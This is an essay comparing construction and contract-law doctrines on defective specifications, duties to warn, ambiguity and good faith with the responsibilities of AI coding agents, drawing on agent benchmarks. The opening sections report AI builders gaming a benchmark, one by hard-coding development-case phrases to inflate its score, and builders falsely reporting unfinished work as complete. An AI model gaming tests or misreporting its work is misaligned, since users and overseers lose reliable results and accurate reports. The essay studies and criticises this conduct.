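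For each Creation and Editing task, the builder received a written requirement and two development cases it could use to test its work and get feedback. The researchers then ran the finished product on six cases the builder never saw, which tested points that the requirement stated but the development cases left out. A language model graded each result from 0 to 100, and a product that crashed, ran out of time or produced no readable output got zero.

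In the paper's main comparison, five models each attempted the ten tasks once, giving 50 Creation runs. Eleven of these runs ended development with a score of 90 or above, and the paper's introduction reports that the agents they delivered averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. The average across all 50 runs was 11.2, so a high development score did not indicate a better agent.

One of the eleven is a plain case of specification gaming. Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, had to build an agent that analyzes databases. It wrote a 2,073-line script that looked for phrases from the two development cases and ran queries prepared for them. Its development score rose from 38 to 99 over ten rounds and ended at 96. The script failed all six held-out cases, five of them within a hundredth of a second, because it didn't recognize the request.

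Other failures were more ordinary. Of the 270 held-out Creation-agent executions that left a trace, 58.1% failed a basic validity check, nearly always because they stopped with an error or ran out of time. Some agents tried to install software in a folder they could not write to. Late edits may also explain part of the drop, since the researchers graded the builder's final files, which could differ from the version that earned the last development score.

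The gap was smaller in a separate experiment. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rebuild all ten Creation agents and gave the finished agents 1,500 seconds per case instead of 600. Four of the agents scored 90 or above at the end of development. Those four averaged 57.2 on the held-out cases, ranging from 16.7 for proving theorems to 81.2 for answering questions about documents. The experiment also used a different grader and a slightly different requirement, so its scores can't be compared directly with those of the main runs. Still, all ten agents did worse on the held-out cases than in development.

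More examples did not reliably solve the problem. On two Creation tasks, providing two development cases instead of none raised the average score by about 30 points, but four cases were no better than two. When the builder was told to write its own cases and run the whole agent, the PDF translator's average rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which was within the normal variation between runs.

The main comparison included none of Anthropic's models, and results varied widely between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol built the same Editing task three times and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about which model is best, but better evidence that passing two examples is a poor test of whether an agent serves its purpose.

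The builders could read everything the held-out cases tested, so these failures concern express requirements, as at Robin Rigg. AgentSWE therefore doesn't show how well agents infer an unstated purpose, but it does suggest that knowing the purpose is often not enough, since the builders had it in writing and still delivered agents that didn't serve it.

Some builders also told the user the work was finished when it wasn't. In the Creation and Optimization runs, 40 final reports claimed completion, and the builder's own records contradicted nine of them. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted some failure. An agent can't pay damages for an unfit result, so the practical equivalent of a strict duty is not to call a job complete until it has evidence that the result works. If it can't get that evidence, it should tell the user what remains unchecked.

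### When a user has made the purpose known and relied on the agent

A user makes a purpose known most clearly by stating it in the prompt. She can also imply it, for example by asking for a chart in a conversation about tomorrow's board meeting. The American "reason to know" test suits agents well because they often read a lot of background material for a task. If an issue description or project file that the agent has read explains what the work is for, the agent has reason to know its purpose. It should not have to guess at a purpose that appears only in a document it had no reason to open.

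Reliance depends on who makes the relevant choice. A user who asks for "a page customers can use on their phones" leaves the design to the agent and relies on its skill. If she insists on a particular software package, she relies on her own judgment in choosing it but still relies on the agent to use it properly. If she chose the package because the agent recommended it, she relies on the agent for that choice too.

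A user can supply part of the specification without taking responsibility for the rest. An experienced engineer who provides a long, precise design is probably relying little on the agent's judgment for the points it covers, while a shop owner who provides a few tests is probably still relying on it heavily, especially if an agent wrote the tests for her.

Whether a customer relied on a contractor can also depend on other people's expertise. Hill Dickinson describes a 1996 case in which a contractor filled a building's foundations with steel slag, a material from the contract's bills of quantities. The slag expanded and damaged the floors. Nobody knew it was unsuitable, and the Court of Appeal held that the customer had not relied on the contractor's skill or judgment. The relative knowledge of the customer, architect, engineers and suppliers was relevant to that question. Similarly, a user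 whose own specialists choose a method relies less on the agent that carries it out.

Reliance can also become unreasonable. If an agent tells the user that it couldn't test a file in the program that will read it, she has a reason to test the file herself before relying on it. A general warning that AI can make mistakes is much less useful, because she still won't know what to check.

In the export task, the owner makes the purpose known by saying "for the accountants", and she relies on the agent to choose the format because she left it open. The agent should look for a file that the accountants have already accepted, or ask which software they use, instead of stopping when the tests pass. If she had specified the separator and date format, she would have relied on the agent to apply them correctly, but not to choose them.

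## Who bears the risk of a defective specification

If the shop owner tells the agent which separator to use and the accountants' software rejects it, the agent has followed her instruction but the file is useless. The same problem has arisen in building contracts for well over a century, because owners often give contractors a finished design that turns out not to work. American and English courts start from opposite rules about who pays.

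### Why the choice of specification moves risk

A contractor must follow a design specification "as a road map," in standard American wording quoted by the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. Under a performance specification, the contractor chooses the means and takes on "a corresponding responsibility for that selection."

An owner who orders a steel beam of a stated size bears the risk that the beam is too weak. If she instead orders a floor that will hold ten tons, the contractor has to choose the beam and replace it if it is too weak. She gives up some control over the method in return for that protection.

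### The dry dock in Brooklyn

The American rule comes from the Supreme Court's *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard, following the government's plans. A six-foot brick sewer crossed the site, so the plans required him to move a section of it and prescribed the new section's dimensions, material and location. He built the new section as drawn, and the government accepted it.

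About a year later, heavy rain coincided with a high tide. The relocated sewer burst in several places and flooded the excavation. Only afterward did it come out that a dam roughly five feet high, inside a connecting sewer, had been diverting most of the water into the smaller, relocated one. Neither the city's plans nor the government's showed the dam, and the officials in charge of the contract didn't know about it. They did know that the sewers in this low-lying area had overflowed before, but nobody had told Spearin.

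Repairing the sewer would have cost only about $3,875. Spearin refused to resume work unless the government took responsibility for the damage and either made the sewers safe or accepted liability for future floods. The government insisted that he was responsible. After fifteen months the Secretary of the Navy canceled the contract, and other contractors finished the dock under very different plans.

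Justice Brandeis began with the ordinary rule that a contractor doing fixed-price work gets no extra money for unforeseen difficulties such as sinking soil. If the contract had not mentioned moving the sewer, Spearin might have borne the risk that the existing drains were inadequate. But the government had prescribed the new section in detail, and Brandeis held that those details carried an implied warranty that a sewer built to them would be adequate.

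The contract also required the contractor to examine the site, check the plans and take responsibility for the work until final acceptance. Brandeis held that these general clauses did not displace the warranty. Spearin did not have to research the history of the local drains, and his duty to check the plans did not extend to "their adequacy to accomplish the purpose in view." He recovered the $81,180.86 he had spent beyond what the government had paid him, plus $60,000 in lost profit, for a total of $141,180.86.

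Bradley's *Texas Legislature Provides Contractors with Limited Protection for Defective Plans and Designs* (2022) counts 36 states that follow the decision at least in part. Texas was an exception. According to Schmid (2022), its courts held for more than 100 years that the contractor bore the risk of a deficient design if the contract did not address it, until a 2021 statute reversed that rule.

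### Where the American warranty stops

The warranty does not cover performance specifications, and the main test is how much discretion the contractor had. In the Federal Circuit's *Sheffield Korte Joint Venture v. Secretary of the Army* (2025), the Army's conceptual drawings for a reserve center in Maryland showed a stormwater facility but left its size and location to the contractor, who also had to meet local rules. The contractor had based its bid on one central system, but Maryland required several smaller features spread over the site. The court found no warranty, so the contractor lost its $1.8 million claim and had to repay $418,406 that the Army had already added to the price.

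Many contracts mix the two kinds of specification, and judges consider each requirement separately. In the Federal Circuit case *Balfour Beatty Construction, LLC v. GSA* (2025), Balfour took over the government's design for a utilities plant when the design was only about 30% complete. One drawing included an instruction to match the existing 18-inch-thick foundations, but the new slab had to be 43 to 53 inches thick to carry the load.

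A contract appeals board had rejected Balfour's foundation claim, partly because the government's consultants had calculated a thickness of 24 inches and Balfour should have asked about the mismatch with the drawing. The court disagreed and sent the claim back to the board. It held that the drawing was definite enough to be a design specification, and noted that even the 24-inch figure was far too low. The ventilation requirements in the same contract were a performance specification, so Balfour had to bear the cost of fitting in larger generators.

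The decision does not bind later courts, but it fits the earlier pattern. ASCE's *Who bears the risk of errors in design-build bridging documents* (2025) reports only a handful of decisions in 30 years on errors in partial designs, most of which favored the builder.

A contractor can also lose the warranty by departing from the design. The law firm Cohen Seglias explains that the warranty protects only contractors who followed the specifications, or who tried to and failed because the specifications were defective.

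A contractor who recognized an error in the specification, or should have, also cannot follow it and then blame the owner, but courts do not expect contractors to search for hidden flaws. ConstructionRisk's *Contractor Wins Claim on Implied Warranty of Specifications* (2011) quotes a federal board's view that a prudent contractor need not "become an amateur structural engineer".

In *White v. Edsall Construction Company, Inc* (2002), the Federal Circuit applied this limit to a helicopter hangar in Montana. The design hung each 21,000-pound door from cables attached at three points. A note on one drawing required bidders to verify the door's details, loads and attachments and to include the cost of any changes in their price. The door manufacturer's owner thought the note hinted at possible problems, but he saw nothing obviously wrong with the drawings. After the Army awarded the contract,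 his company discovered that three points would not work and claimed $70,000 for a design with four.

The court held the Army responsible because the flaw was hidden and the note was too general. The note asked bidders to check matters such as weight and dimensions but did not warn them that the design itself might fail. Only an express and specific disclaimer would have moved that risk to the contractor.

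### Blackfriars Bridge and the English rule

English law implied no such warranty in an 1876 case about Blackfriars Bridge in London. Thorn had contracted to take down the old bridge and build a new one on foundations made with wrought-iron caissons, large chambers for building under water. The caissons did not work as designed, and he lost time and money when the plan changed. He finished the bridge and argued that his employer had impliedly warranted that it could be built as specified. The House of Lords unanimously rejected the argument.

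isurv's *Thorn v London Corp* notes that the documents described the plans as "believed to be correct" but did not guarantee them. Lord Chelmsford, in the summary *Thorn v Mayor and Commonality of London*, thought common prudence required a contractor to find out before bidding whether every part of the work was practicable. Lord Cairns left one way out. If the changed work was so unexpected that it fell outside the contract altogether, the contractor could refuse to do it or insist on a reasonable price for it.

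The House of Lords reached a similar decision in a case where the customer had specified girders too thin for the contractor to make. According to isurv's *Tharsis Sulphur & Copper Company v McElroy & Sons*, the contractor had taken the risk that it could not make girders of those dimensions, so it could not recover the extra cost of thicker ones.

The best reason for the English rule is that a bidder sees the plans before it names a price, and can investigate, ask for a guarantee, charge more or decline the job. An employer who accepts a fixed price has paid for certainty, and may know less about construction than the builder does. The rule is especially easy to defend in Thorn's own case, since an implied warranty would have given him the guarantee that the employer had withheld in the documents.

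The best reason for the American rule is that the owner controls the design. In *Coghlin Electrical Contractors, Inc. v. Gilbane Building Co.* (2015), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court relied on the principle that a party is responsible for defects in the phase of the work that it controls and claims to have skill in. An owner who forbids changes to a design is in the best position to correct it. Another reason is cost. The construction lawyer Harrison Goo warns that weakening the warranty makes contractors raise their bids and ask more questions beforehand. Every bidder would have to allow for flaws that the owner's designer could have looked for once.

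The American rule is the better starting point for AI agents. An agent usually starts work as soon as it receives an instruction, with no chance to inspect the job and price the risk, so the main justification for the English rule does not apply. Lord Chelmsford's call for prudence still applies to some extent, because an agent can often test a prescribed method in seconds.

### Dictating a method or stating a goal

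Whoever chooses the method, the user or the agent, is responsible for its flaws. Suppose a toy seller tells an agent to forecast December sales by averaging the previous three months. The forecast will miss the Christmas peak because of the method she specified. If she had asked only for the best available forecast and the agent had used the same average, the agent would have been at fault.

Most prompts combine methods and goals, so it makes sense to assess each instruction separately, as the court did with the foundations and the ventilation. An agent that replaces the prescribed method without asking becomes responsible for the replacement. A general request to "double-check everything" is like the note on the hangar drawing. It covers the agent's arithmetic and data, but it does not make the agent answerable for the user's method. The agent would be answerable for the method if the user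 asked it to check, for example, whether a three-month average suits a seasonal business.

The rule allocates fault for flaws the agent could not reasonably have noticed, so it does not excuse an agent that notices the Christmas problem and does not report it.

### Benchmarks that failed correct work

Who is responsible for a defect matters most when someone scores or trains the agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a description of a software problem and the project's code, but never sees the tests that will grade its fix. The benchmark's makers are in the owner's position, and the model cannot see a flawed test, just as Spearin could not see the dam.

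OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems. OpenAI had picked tasks that its model struggled with, so these percentages don't describe the whole benchmark. The review found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

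One task was to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a working solution that used any other name failed immediately. Another task came from a change that fixed three separate problems with a mathematical function. The tests covered all three problems, although the description covered only one.

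OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while engineers working separately found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Some of these flaws could help the agent, because some tests checked so little that incomplete work could pass. The audits concern evaluation, but if a developer also used such tests as a training reward, each flaw would encourage a different bad habit.

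| Flaw in the task | Effect on the score | What training on that score would encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on an unstated detail | Correct work can fail | Guessing or remembering the detail |
| Prompt omits a requirement that the tests enforce | Work that meets the prompt can fail | Adding things nobody asked for |
| Tests check too little | Incomplete work can pass | Doing only what the tests check |
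| Prompt is misleading | Following the prompt can fail | Disregarding instructions |

There is already evidence that remembering the real software helps. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly request. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the real software had added this parameter around that version. A high score on defective tasks may therefore reflect exposure to the answers more than skill.

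A test can require a wrong answer. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 tasks, describes a task about an operator that should report whether a value is absent from a list. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return "true", but the test expects "false". The test came from a version of the software that contained this bug. Rewarding a model for passing the test would teach it to reproduce the bug.

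Still, if the prompt left out a requirement that the agent could have found in the project, the agent, rather than the task writer, is fairly to blame for missing it. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each project's code so they could distinguish gaps that nearby code and conventions would resolve from requirements nobody could have inferred. If the agent could not have found the requirement, the developer should repair or discard the task before training on it or counting the failure against the agent.

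### When the agent helped write the specification

The control argument is weaker when the builder contributed to the design. In the Massachusetts case, a state agency hired Gilbane to manage the construction of a psychiatric hospital while the design was still incomplete. Gilbane had to review the drawings continually and advise on them. An electrical subcontractor later sued Gilbane for its extra costs, alleging, among other things, that the design left two feet of space above the ceilings for equipment that needed about five. Gilbane tried to pass the claim on to the state.

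The trial judge thought Gilbane's role ruled out any warranty from the state. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court disagreed, because the state could reject Gilbane's advice and had the final decision on the design. But the court narrowed the warranty so that Gilbane could recover only if it had relied on the plans reasonably and in good faith. Such reliance is harder to show the more design responsibility a manager has.

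The Texas Legislature's *Responsibility for Defects in Plans and Specifications* limits the contractor's protection more firmly. It excludes parts of a design for which the contractor was responsible, and it doesn't count plans from the contractor's own agents and consultants as someone else's design.

Coding agents often propose a plan, wait for the user's approval and then carry it out. Her approval alone should not make her responsible for the plan's technical flaws, since she was probably relying on the agent's skill. If she insisted on changing one step against the agent's advice, she is responsible for that step. And if one agent writes the plan and another from the same product writes the code, the second cannot treat the plan as one the user supplied, just as a Texas contractor cannot blame the owner for defects in its own consultant's drawings.

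In the export task, the owner is responsible for the wrong tax rate in the test if she or her accountants wrote it, and an export that fails because it uses the correct rate should not count against the agent. If the agent wrote the test last month and she merely accepted it, the agent is responsible for the error.

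## Duties to warn of defects and ask about ambiguities

An agent that notices a wrong tax rate in the owner's test and says nothing has served her badly, even if the mistake is hers. English courts impose a duty to warn on contractors who see that the instructions they were given are dangerous, and some judges have extended it to designs that merely won't work. In the United States, bidders on federal contracts must ask about an obvious contradiction before they name a price.

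### The roof at Ford's research centre

Ford hired Plant Construction to install two engine mounts at a research centre in Essex. Plant's subcontractor, JMH, had to remove part of the support under a roof column and temporarily prop up the roof. According to SCL's *Is There a Duty to Warn?* (2003), Ford's site manager had firm views about the props and gave JMH precise orders. The arrangement was obviously unsafe, and JMH knew it but followed the orders anyway. The roof collapsed when nobody was underneath.

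CMS's *Contractor's duty to warn restated* explains that the trial judge did not hold JMH responsible for the design because a change to the subcontract obliged JMH to obey Ford's representative. JMH had raised its doubts with Plant several times, but the judge still made it pay 20% of the damages because he thought it had not done enough to warn Plant.

In December 1999, in Plant Construction v Clive Adams, the Court of Appeal agreed that JMH had a duty to warn. The court found an "overwhelming case" that an experienced contractor's duty of care and skill includes warning the client when the contractor sees that a design is obviously dangerous. Because JMH had to obey Ford, someone else was responsible for the design, but JMH still had to warn Plant properly.

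CMS's *Is there a duty to warn* reports that JMH should have objected more insistently and, as a last resort, refused to do the work. SCL adds that it should have taken the matter up the management chain.

A client who sues over a missing warning also has to show that a warning would have made a difference. The Court of Appeal sent that question back to the trial judge. SCL notes that project teams often circulate written warnings and lists of risks that nobody acts on. An agent's warning about the tax rate could easily be ignored too if it appears near the end of a long log.

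### How far the duty to warn reaches

The Court of Appeal left open whether a contractor must warn of a danger it should have noticed but didn't, and whether the duty covers defects that aren't dangerous. Earlier judges had disagreed about both questions.

Judge Newey took the broad view. In one case, the plans wrongly showed that the walls around some chimney-breasts carried no load. The builder removed them without propping, and the floors above shifted. Newey held that the plans should have given any competent builder "grave doubts". In a case about an office block, he held that the contractor had to report any design fault it believed would stop the building from working satisfactorily. He thought both companies would have agreed to this at once, as the officious bystander test requires.

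Other judges were more cautious. One rejected a duty to warn about the floors of a book warehouse because the owner had commissioned the design from experts and was not relying on the builder to check it.

Mr Justice Akenhead ruled on the duty to warn in a case about a collapsed London flat. PNBA's *Goldswain (and Anor) v Beltec Limited (t/a BCS Consulting) (and Anor)* (2015) quotes his view that this duty is part of a professional's duty of care. It can arise when a careful professional "ought to have known" of a danger, but a possibility that someone will work badly in future is unlikely to be enough. The engineer in the case inspected the first section of new foundations, told the builder to redo it and explained the drawings. The builder then left out essential parts of the design. The engineer was not liable because the building was in no danger when he visited.

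isurv's *Aurum Investments Ltd v Avonforce Ltd* summarizes an earlier case on the same limit. A subcontractor strengthened some foundations, and about two months later the main contractor dug a basement beside them without supporting the sides. The foundations collapsed. The subcontractor had no duty to warn about this, since it did not know how the contractor would dig and had no reason to expect carelessness.

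A client's own instructions can also narrow the duty. Mills & Reeve's *Multi-million-pound defective design claim out of time* (2023) describes a claim over a cancer centre in Leeds. The contractor, Lendlease, told its fire engineer, Aecom, to revise the fire strategy to match a plant room that lacked the planned fire separation. Lendlease specified the changes and made clear it was relying on its own judgement. Aecom accepted that it should have pointed out the breach of fire standards, but the court held that the contract did not require this. The ruling is a poor model for AI agents, because an agent can mention a fire risk in one sentence.

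These cases suggest that an agent should report faults that it notices, or that a competent person doing the same task would notice. It does not have to predict every mistake that others might make with its work. The fault may lie slightly outside the task. In *Hart Investments Ltd v Terence Maurice Charles Fidler* (Technology and Construction Court, 2007), the judge held that an engineer hired for a building's permanent structure must act if he sees that the temporary supports are putting it in immediate danger. The judge relied on the comparison with a dentist who notices decay in the next tooth.

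### Patent and latent ambiguities

An instruction may also be unclear rather than wrong. American courts normally read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, a rule called *contra proferentem*. A builder who priced a government job on a reasonable reading of an unclear clause can therefore hold the government to that reading. This protection covers latent ambiguities, which the Federal Circuit's *K-Con, Inc. v. Secretary of the Army* (2018) describes as "neither glaring nor substantial nor patently obvious."

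A patent ambiguity is one that a reasonable bidder would notice. According to *Interstate General Government Contractors Inc*, such an ambiguity creates a duty to ask "regardless of the reasonableness of the contractor's interpretation." A bidder who doesn't ask can't rely on its own reading. Later decisions trace this rule to cases such as the Court of Claims' *Beacon Construction Company of Massachusetts v. United States* (1963).

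The usual test for a patent ambiguity, quoted in Blank Rome's *New Federal Circuit Guidance Regarding Patent and Latent Ambiguities*, is whether there was "an obvious omission, inconsistency or discrepancy of significance" that reasonable care would have revealed. Under *Jefferson Construction Co of Florida v. United States*, bidders don't have to ask about every problem of interpretation. But a discrepancy can be significant even if little money depends on it. PubKGroup reports a dispute over which party had to supply some circuit breakers. The contractor argued that the breakers were too small a share of the price to matter, but the court found the ambiguity patent.

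The Federal Circuit's *Korte Construction Co. v. Secretary of the Army* (2026) shows that a contractor can lose money by not asking about an apparent mistake. Korte bid to build a hangar at Tinker Air Force Base. The specification required the builder to extend the base's chilled-water piping to the hangar and provide a connection for future projects, but the base had no chilled-water system. Korte noticed this while working out its price, decided the clause was a drafting mistake and didn't ask. Its proposal stated that it was making no "deviations, exceptions or assumptions". After Korte won the contract, worth about $72.8 million, the Army removed the pipes from the job and deducted $493,639 for them.

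The court upheld the deduction, mainly because the only reasonable reading of the documents required the pipes. It also reasoned that Korte had a duty to ask, because Korte knew before bidding that its own reading meant ignoring an express requirement. The decision does not bind later courts.

Korte could have settled the matter with one question before the deadline. The result still seems harsh, because the Army wrote the faulty clause and then recovered money for pipes it no longer wanted. But if bidders could safely keep quiet, they could base their price on the cheaper reading and argue for it after winning.

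More ambiguities should count as patent for an AI agent than for a human bidder, because an agent can search a whole project in seconds, while a person preparing a bid may miss a conflict between two pages. If the shop's settings list a fiscal year ending in June but its earlier exports run from January to December, the agent should raise the conflict. If nothing the agent had reason to open suggests a second meaning, the ambiguity is latent, and the owner can't fairly blame the agent for a reasonable guess.

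### When a question is worth its cost

A court decides afterward whether a contractor should have asked. An agent has to decide before it acts, and it can do so by comparing two costs. If *p* is the chance that its reading is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong reading and *C* the cost of asking, it should ask when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

The burden of asking (*C*) includes the owner's time, the interruption and any delay. The rule can also be written as *p* > *C* / *L*, so the more damage a mistake would do (*L*), the less doubt (*p*) it takes to justify a question.

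Suppose the owner adds "and clear out the old exports" to her instruction. The agent is unsure whether to leave canceled orders out of the new file, and whether the old exports exist anywhere else. With invented numbers, the two choices look like this:

| Step | Chance of a wrong reading | Cost if wrong | Expected cost | Cost of asking | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out canceled orders | 20% | $5 to run the export again | $1 | $3 | Go ahead |
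| Delete the old exports | 2% | $10,000 to rebuild lost records | $200 | $3 | Ask |

The agent should ask about the deletion, even though it is much more confident about that step than about the canceled orders. A question about canceled orders would be worthwhile only if the chance of error were above 60%, while a question about the deletion is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.03%.

The agent can sometimes change these numbers. It may be able to look up the answer, which costs the owner nothing. It could also move the old exports to an archive folder and tell her, so that a mistake would be easy to reverse. But a step may be reversible only for a while. A file with the wrong orders costs $5 to replace today, but far more once the accountants have used it in a tax return.

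The rule's weak point is that the agent has to estimate *p* itself and may be overconfident. It may also ignore *L*, as the agents in UnderSpecBench seemed to do when they acted about as often on shared systems as on contained ones. For permanent deletions, the threshold is so low that the agent doesn't need a precise estimate of *p*. It should ask unless it can confirm that another copy exists.

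### Grouping questions

Much of the cost of a question comes from interrupting someone. Suppose $2.50 of the $3 is for the interruption and $0.50 is for reading and answering. Four questions then cost $12 if sent separately and $4.50 if sent in one message.

Grouping also changes which questions are worth asking. Asking about canceled orders would save only $1 on average, which doesn't justify a separate interruption. If the agent is already writing to the owner about the deletion, adding the question costs $0.50 and is worthwhile. An agent should therefore look through the whole task for likely questions before it starts, much as a bidder does before naming a price. While it waits for answers, it can work on the parts that don't depend on them.

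The formula also leaves out the harm of asking too many questions. A user who gets a dozen trivial questions may start approving everything without reading, including the deletion. The agent should ask the question with the most at stake first and drop any whose answer wouldn't change what it does.

### Stating an assumption, warning and refusing

Asking isn't the only alternative to guessing silently.

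| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed silently | Any ordinary choice would do | Naming the new file |
| State an assumption | One reading is likely, and the owner can correct it in time | Leaving out canceled orders and telling her so |
| Ask and wait | A mistake would be costly or permanent | Deleting the old exports |
| Refuse | Even a clear instruction would seriously harm someone | Emailing customers' full card numbers without encryption |

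A stated assumption protects the owner only if she reads it before she relies on the work, so it belongs at the top of the agent's message. When an action cannot be undone, asking her first is better than stating an assumption, because her correction would come too late.

A warning is different from all of these because it concerns an instruction that is clear but mistaken. The agent should tell the owner that the tax rate in the test is wrong, give the correct rate and explain how it knows. If she has a business reason for a choice that the agent considers unwise, she may overrule the agent, and a second warning would usually be a nuisance. JMH's duty went further because people could have died. Even when the agent is right to refuse, it can usually refuse only the harmful step and finish the rest of the job.

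### Whether agents gain from asking

The benchmark *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tests how well coding agents can build software from a vague request if they are allowed to ask questions. The researchers started with 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages. They wrote a full description of what each project does, averaging 6,764 tokens, and then cut it to a request averaging 276. The agent can ask a simulated user up to 16 questions.

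Another language model played the user. It could give only answers the researchers had prepared, or a standard reply if none matched, so it could not invent requirements. Each reply could cover up to three missing points, and a task had slightly more than 20 on average, so 16 questions were enough in principle to recover them all.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases, and GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%. No model produced more than 13 projects that passed every case. Newer models would probably do better, but the comparisons within the experiment are more informative than the scores.

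The agents used between 71% and 95% of their question allowance on average. Most of the questions were relevant, though 20–29% matched none of the prepared answers. Since the setup gave the agents a user to question, the experiment is weak evidence of whether an agent would stop to ask unprompted, and UnderSpecBench is better evidence of that.

GPT-5.5 recovered 73.7% of the missing requirements and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 69.6%, yet Opus's code scored one point higher. Peng and colleagues conclude that recovering more requirements does not ensure better code. That difference is weak evidence for their conclusion, and among all six models, those that recovered more requirements generally scored higher.

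They also changed the model that played the user but kept the same coding agent, GLM-5.1. With one replacement, the share of requirements recovered rose from 63.8% to 75.2%, but the share of test cases passed fell from 37.4% to 27.4%. This fits their conclusion, but it also means the recovery figure depends partly on how readily the simulated user matches a question to an answer.

In a version that gives stronger evidence, the researchers added every prepared answer to the short request before the agent began. Four of the six models still did worse than with the full description. The answers were a list of fragments, and the agents apparently had trouble combining them and remembering them through a long job. An agent that has received several answers may therefore do better if it first rewrites them and the original request as a single specification.

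On a subset of 50 smaller projects, the researchers varied how many questions GLM-5.1 could ask.

| Questions allowed | Missing requirements recovered | Test cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57.9% | 22.9% |
| 16 | 63.8% | 37.4% |
| 24 | 71.4% | 34.4% |

The gain from 8 to 16 is large. The fall from 16 to 24 could be due to chance, since it is only three points for one model on 50 projects. Still, the extra questions recovered more requirements without improving the software, and a larger share of questions matched no prepared answer. The simulated user also never got tired or annoyed, so the experiment understates the downside of asking too many questions.

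The researchers got a bigger improvement without any extra questions. They gave GLM-5.1 example inputs and correct outputs as files it could run, although it could already get the same examples by asking. Its score rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though it recovered slightly fewer requirements than before. The files let the agent check its work as it went. If the shop's agent can ask only one thing about the accountants' format, it should probably ask for a file that their software has already accepted.

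ICAE-Bench does not test the duty to warn, because its prepared answers are meant to agree with one another and with working software. An earlier benchmark, HumanEvalComm, comes closer. According to Peng and colleagues, its designers made short programming problems inconsistent, ambiguous or incomplete, then examined whether models asked useful questions. But these problems involve single functions, where a wrong guess usually affects only a few lines. A fuller test would give an agent a long job containing a contradiction and record separately whether the agent noticed it and whether it told the user. An agent might notice a problem and say nothing, as Korte did about the base's lack of a chilled-water system.

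## Good faith and literal compliance

An agent that finds a contradiction in its instructions can keep quiet about it and even exploit it, by meeting the easiest requirement exactly and reporting that the job is done. Contract law addresses this kind of conduct through good faith, which limits how a party may use the rights and perform the duties stated in a contract.

American law applies the limit widely. *Foundational Principles of Contract Law* (Eisenberg, 2018) notes that section 205 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts imposes "a duty of good faith and fair dealing" on each party to every contract. The duty covers both performing the contract and enforcing it. Section 1-304 of the Uniform Commercial Code, enacted in New Hampshire as *Obligation of Good Faith* (New Hampshire General Court, 2006), puts a similar obligation into every contract and duty that the Code governs.

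Feinman (2014) points out that Section 205 doesn't specify what the duty of good faith requires, so most of the detail is in the official comments. Newman (1997) reports that the comments list evading the spirit of the bargain as an example of bad faith. A party can act in bad faith by doing nothing, or while believing that its conduct is justified.

Good faith is separate from the duty of care. According to CALI's *Official Comments to Article 3*, fair dealing concerns how fairly a person acts, not how carefully. An agent that miscounts some orders has been careless. If it notices the mistake and hides it, it has also acted in bad faith.

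### Using a right honestly

*Bhasin v. Hrynew* (2014), a Supreme Court of Canada decision, concerned Harish Bhasin, who sold education savings plans in Alberta for the company Can-Am. His three-year contract renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' written notice. A competitor, Larry Hrynew, pressed Can-Am to force a merger of his agency and Bhasin's.

Can-Am appointed Hrynew to audit its dealers, including Bhasin, and misled Bhasin by telling him that Hrynew had to keep the information confidential. In June 2000 it outlined a plan to the securities regulator in which Bhasin would work for Hrynew's agency. Bhasin did not know about the plan, and when he asked that August whether the merger was a "done deal", Can-Am answered equivocally. In May 2001 Can-Am gave notice that it would not renew his contract. Hrynew's agency then recruited most of his sales staff.

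The court left Can-Am's express right not to renew intact, but it recognized a new duty in all contracts not to lie to the other party or knowingly mislead it about matters directly linked to performance. Bhasin recovered $87,000, the value of his business around when the contract ended.

Justice Cromwell based this duty on a broader principle that parties must generally perform honestly and reasonably, and not capriciously or arbitrarily. He added that a party doesn't have to volunteer information or put the other side's interests first, and that judges should not use good faith as a pretext for examining the parties' motives.

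Those limits suit two businesses dealing at arm's length. A human agent also owes her principal loyalty, so the Canadian duty is better treated as a minimum for an AI agent. An agent that kept quiet about the wrong tax rate without lying could satisfy Cromwell's rule but would breach its duty to warn.

### English reluctance

The England and Wales High Court's *Yam Seng Pte Limited v. International Trade Corporation Limited* (2013) concerned Yam Seng, a company that sold Manchester United fragrances in duty-free shops. Yam Seng worried that ordinary shops in Singapore were charging less. In January 2010 its supplier, ITC, told it that the local distributor had been instructed to raise the shop price to S$65. ITC had not yet sent this instruction. It did so three days later, the distributor refused, and ITC left Yam Seng believing that the price was going up.

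Mr Justice Leggatt held that this dishonesty alone justified Yam Seng in ending the contract. He found an implied duty of good faith with two main parts. The first is honesty, together with other standards of commercial conduct that everyone takes for granted. The second is fidelity to the bargain, which means reading the contract's language to promote the purposes expressed or implicit in it. The test is objective and depends on whether reasonable and honest people would find the conduct commercially unacceptable.

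Leggatt refused to imply a promise that everything ITC told Yam Seng would be true, because an honest mistake is not bad faith. He also doubted that English law was ready to imply a duty of good faith in all commercial contracts, and he derived the duty in this case from the facts of the deal.

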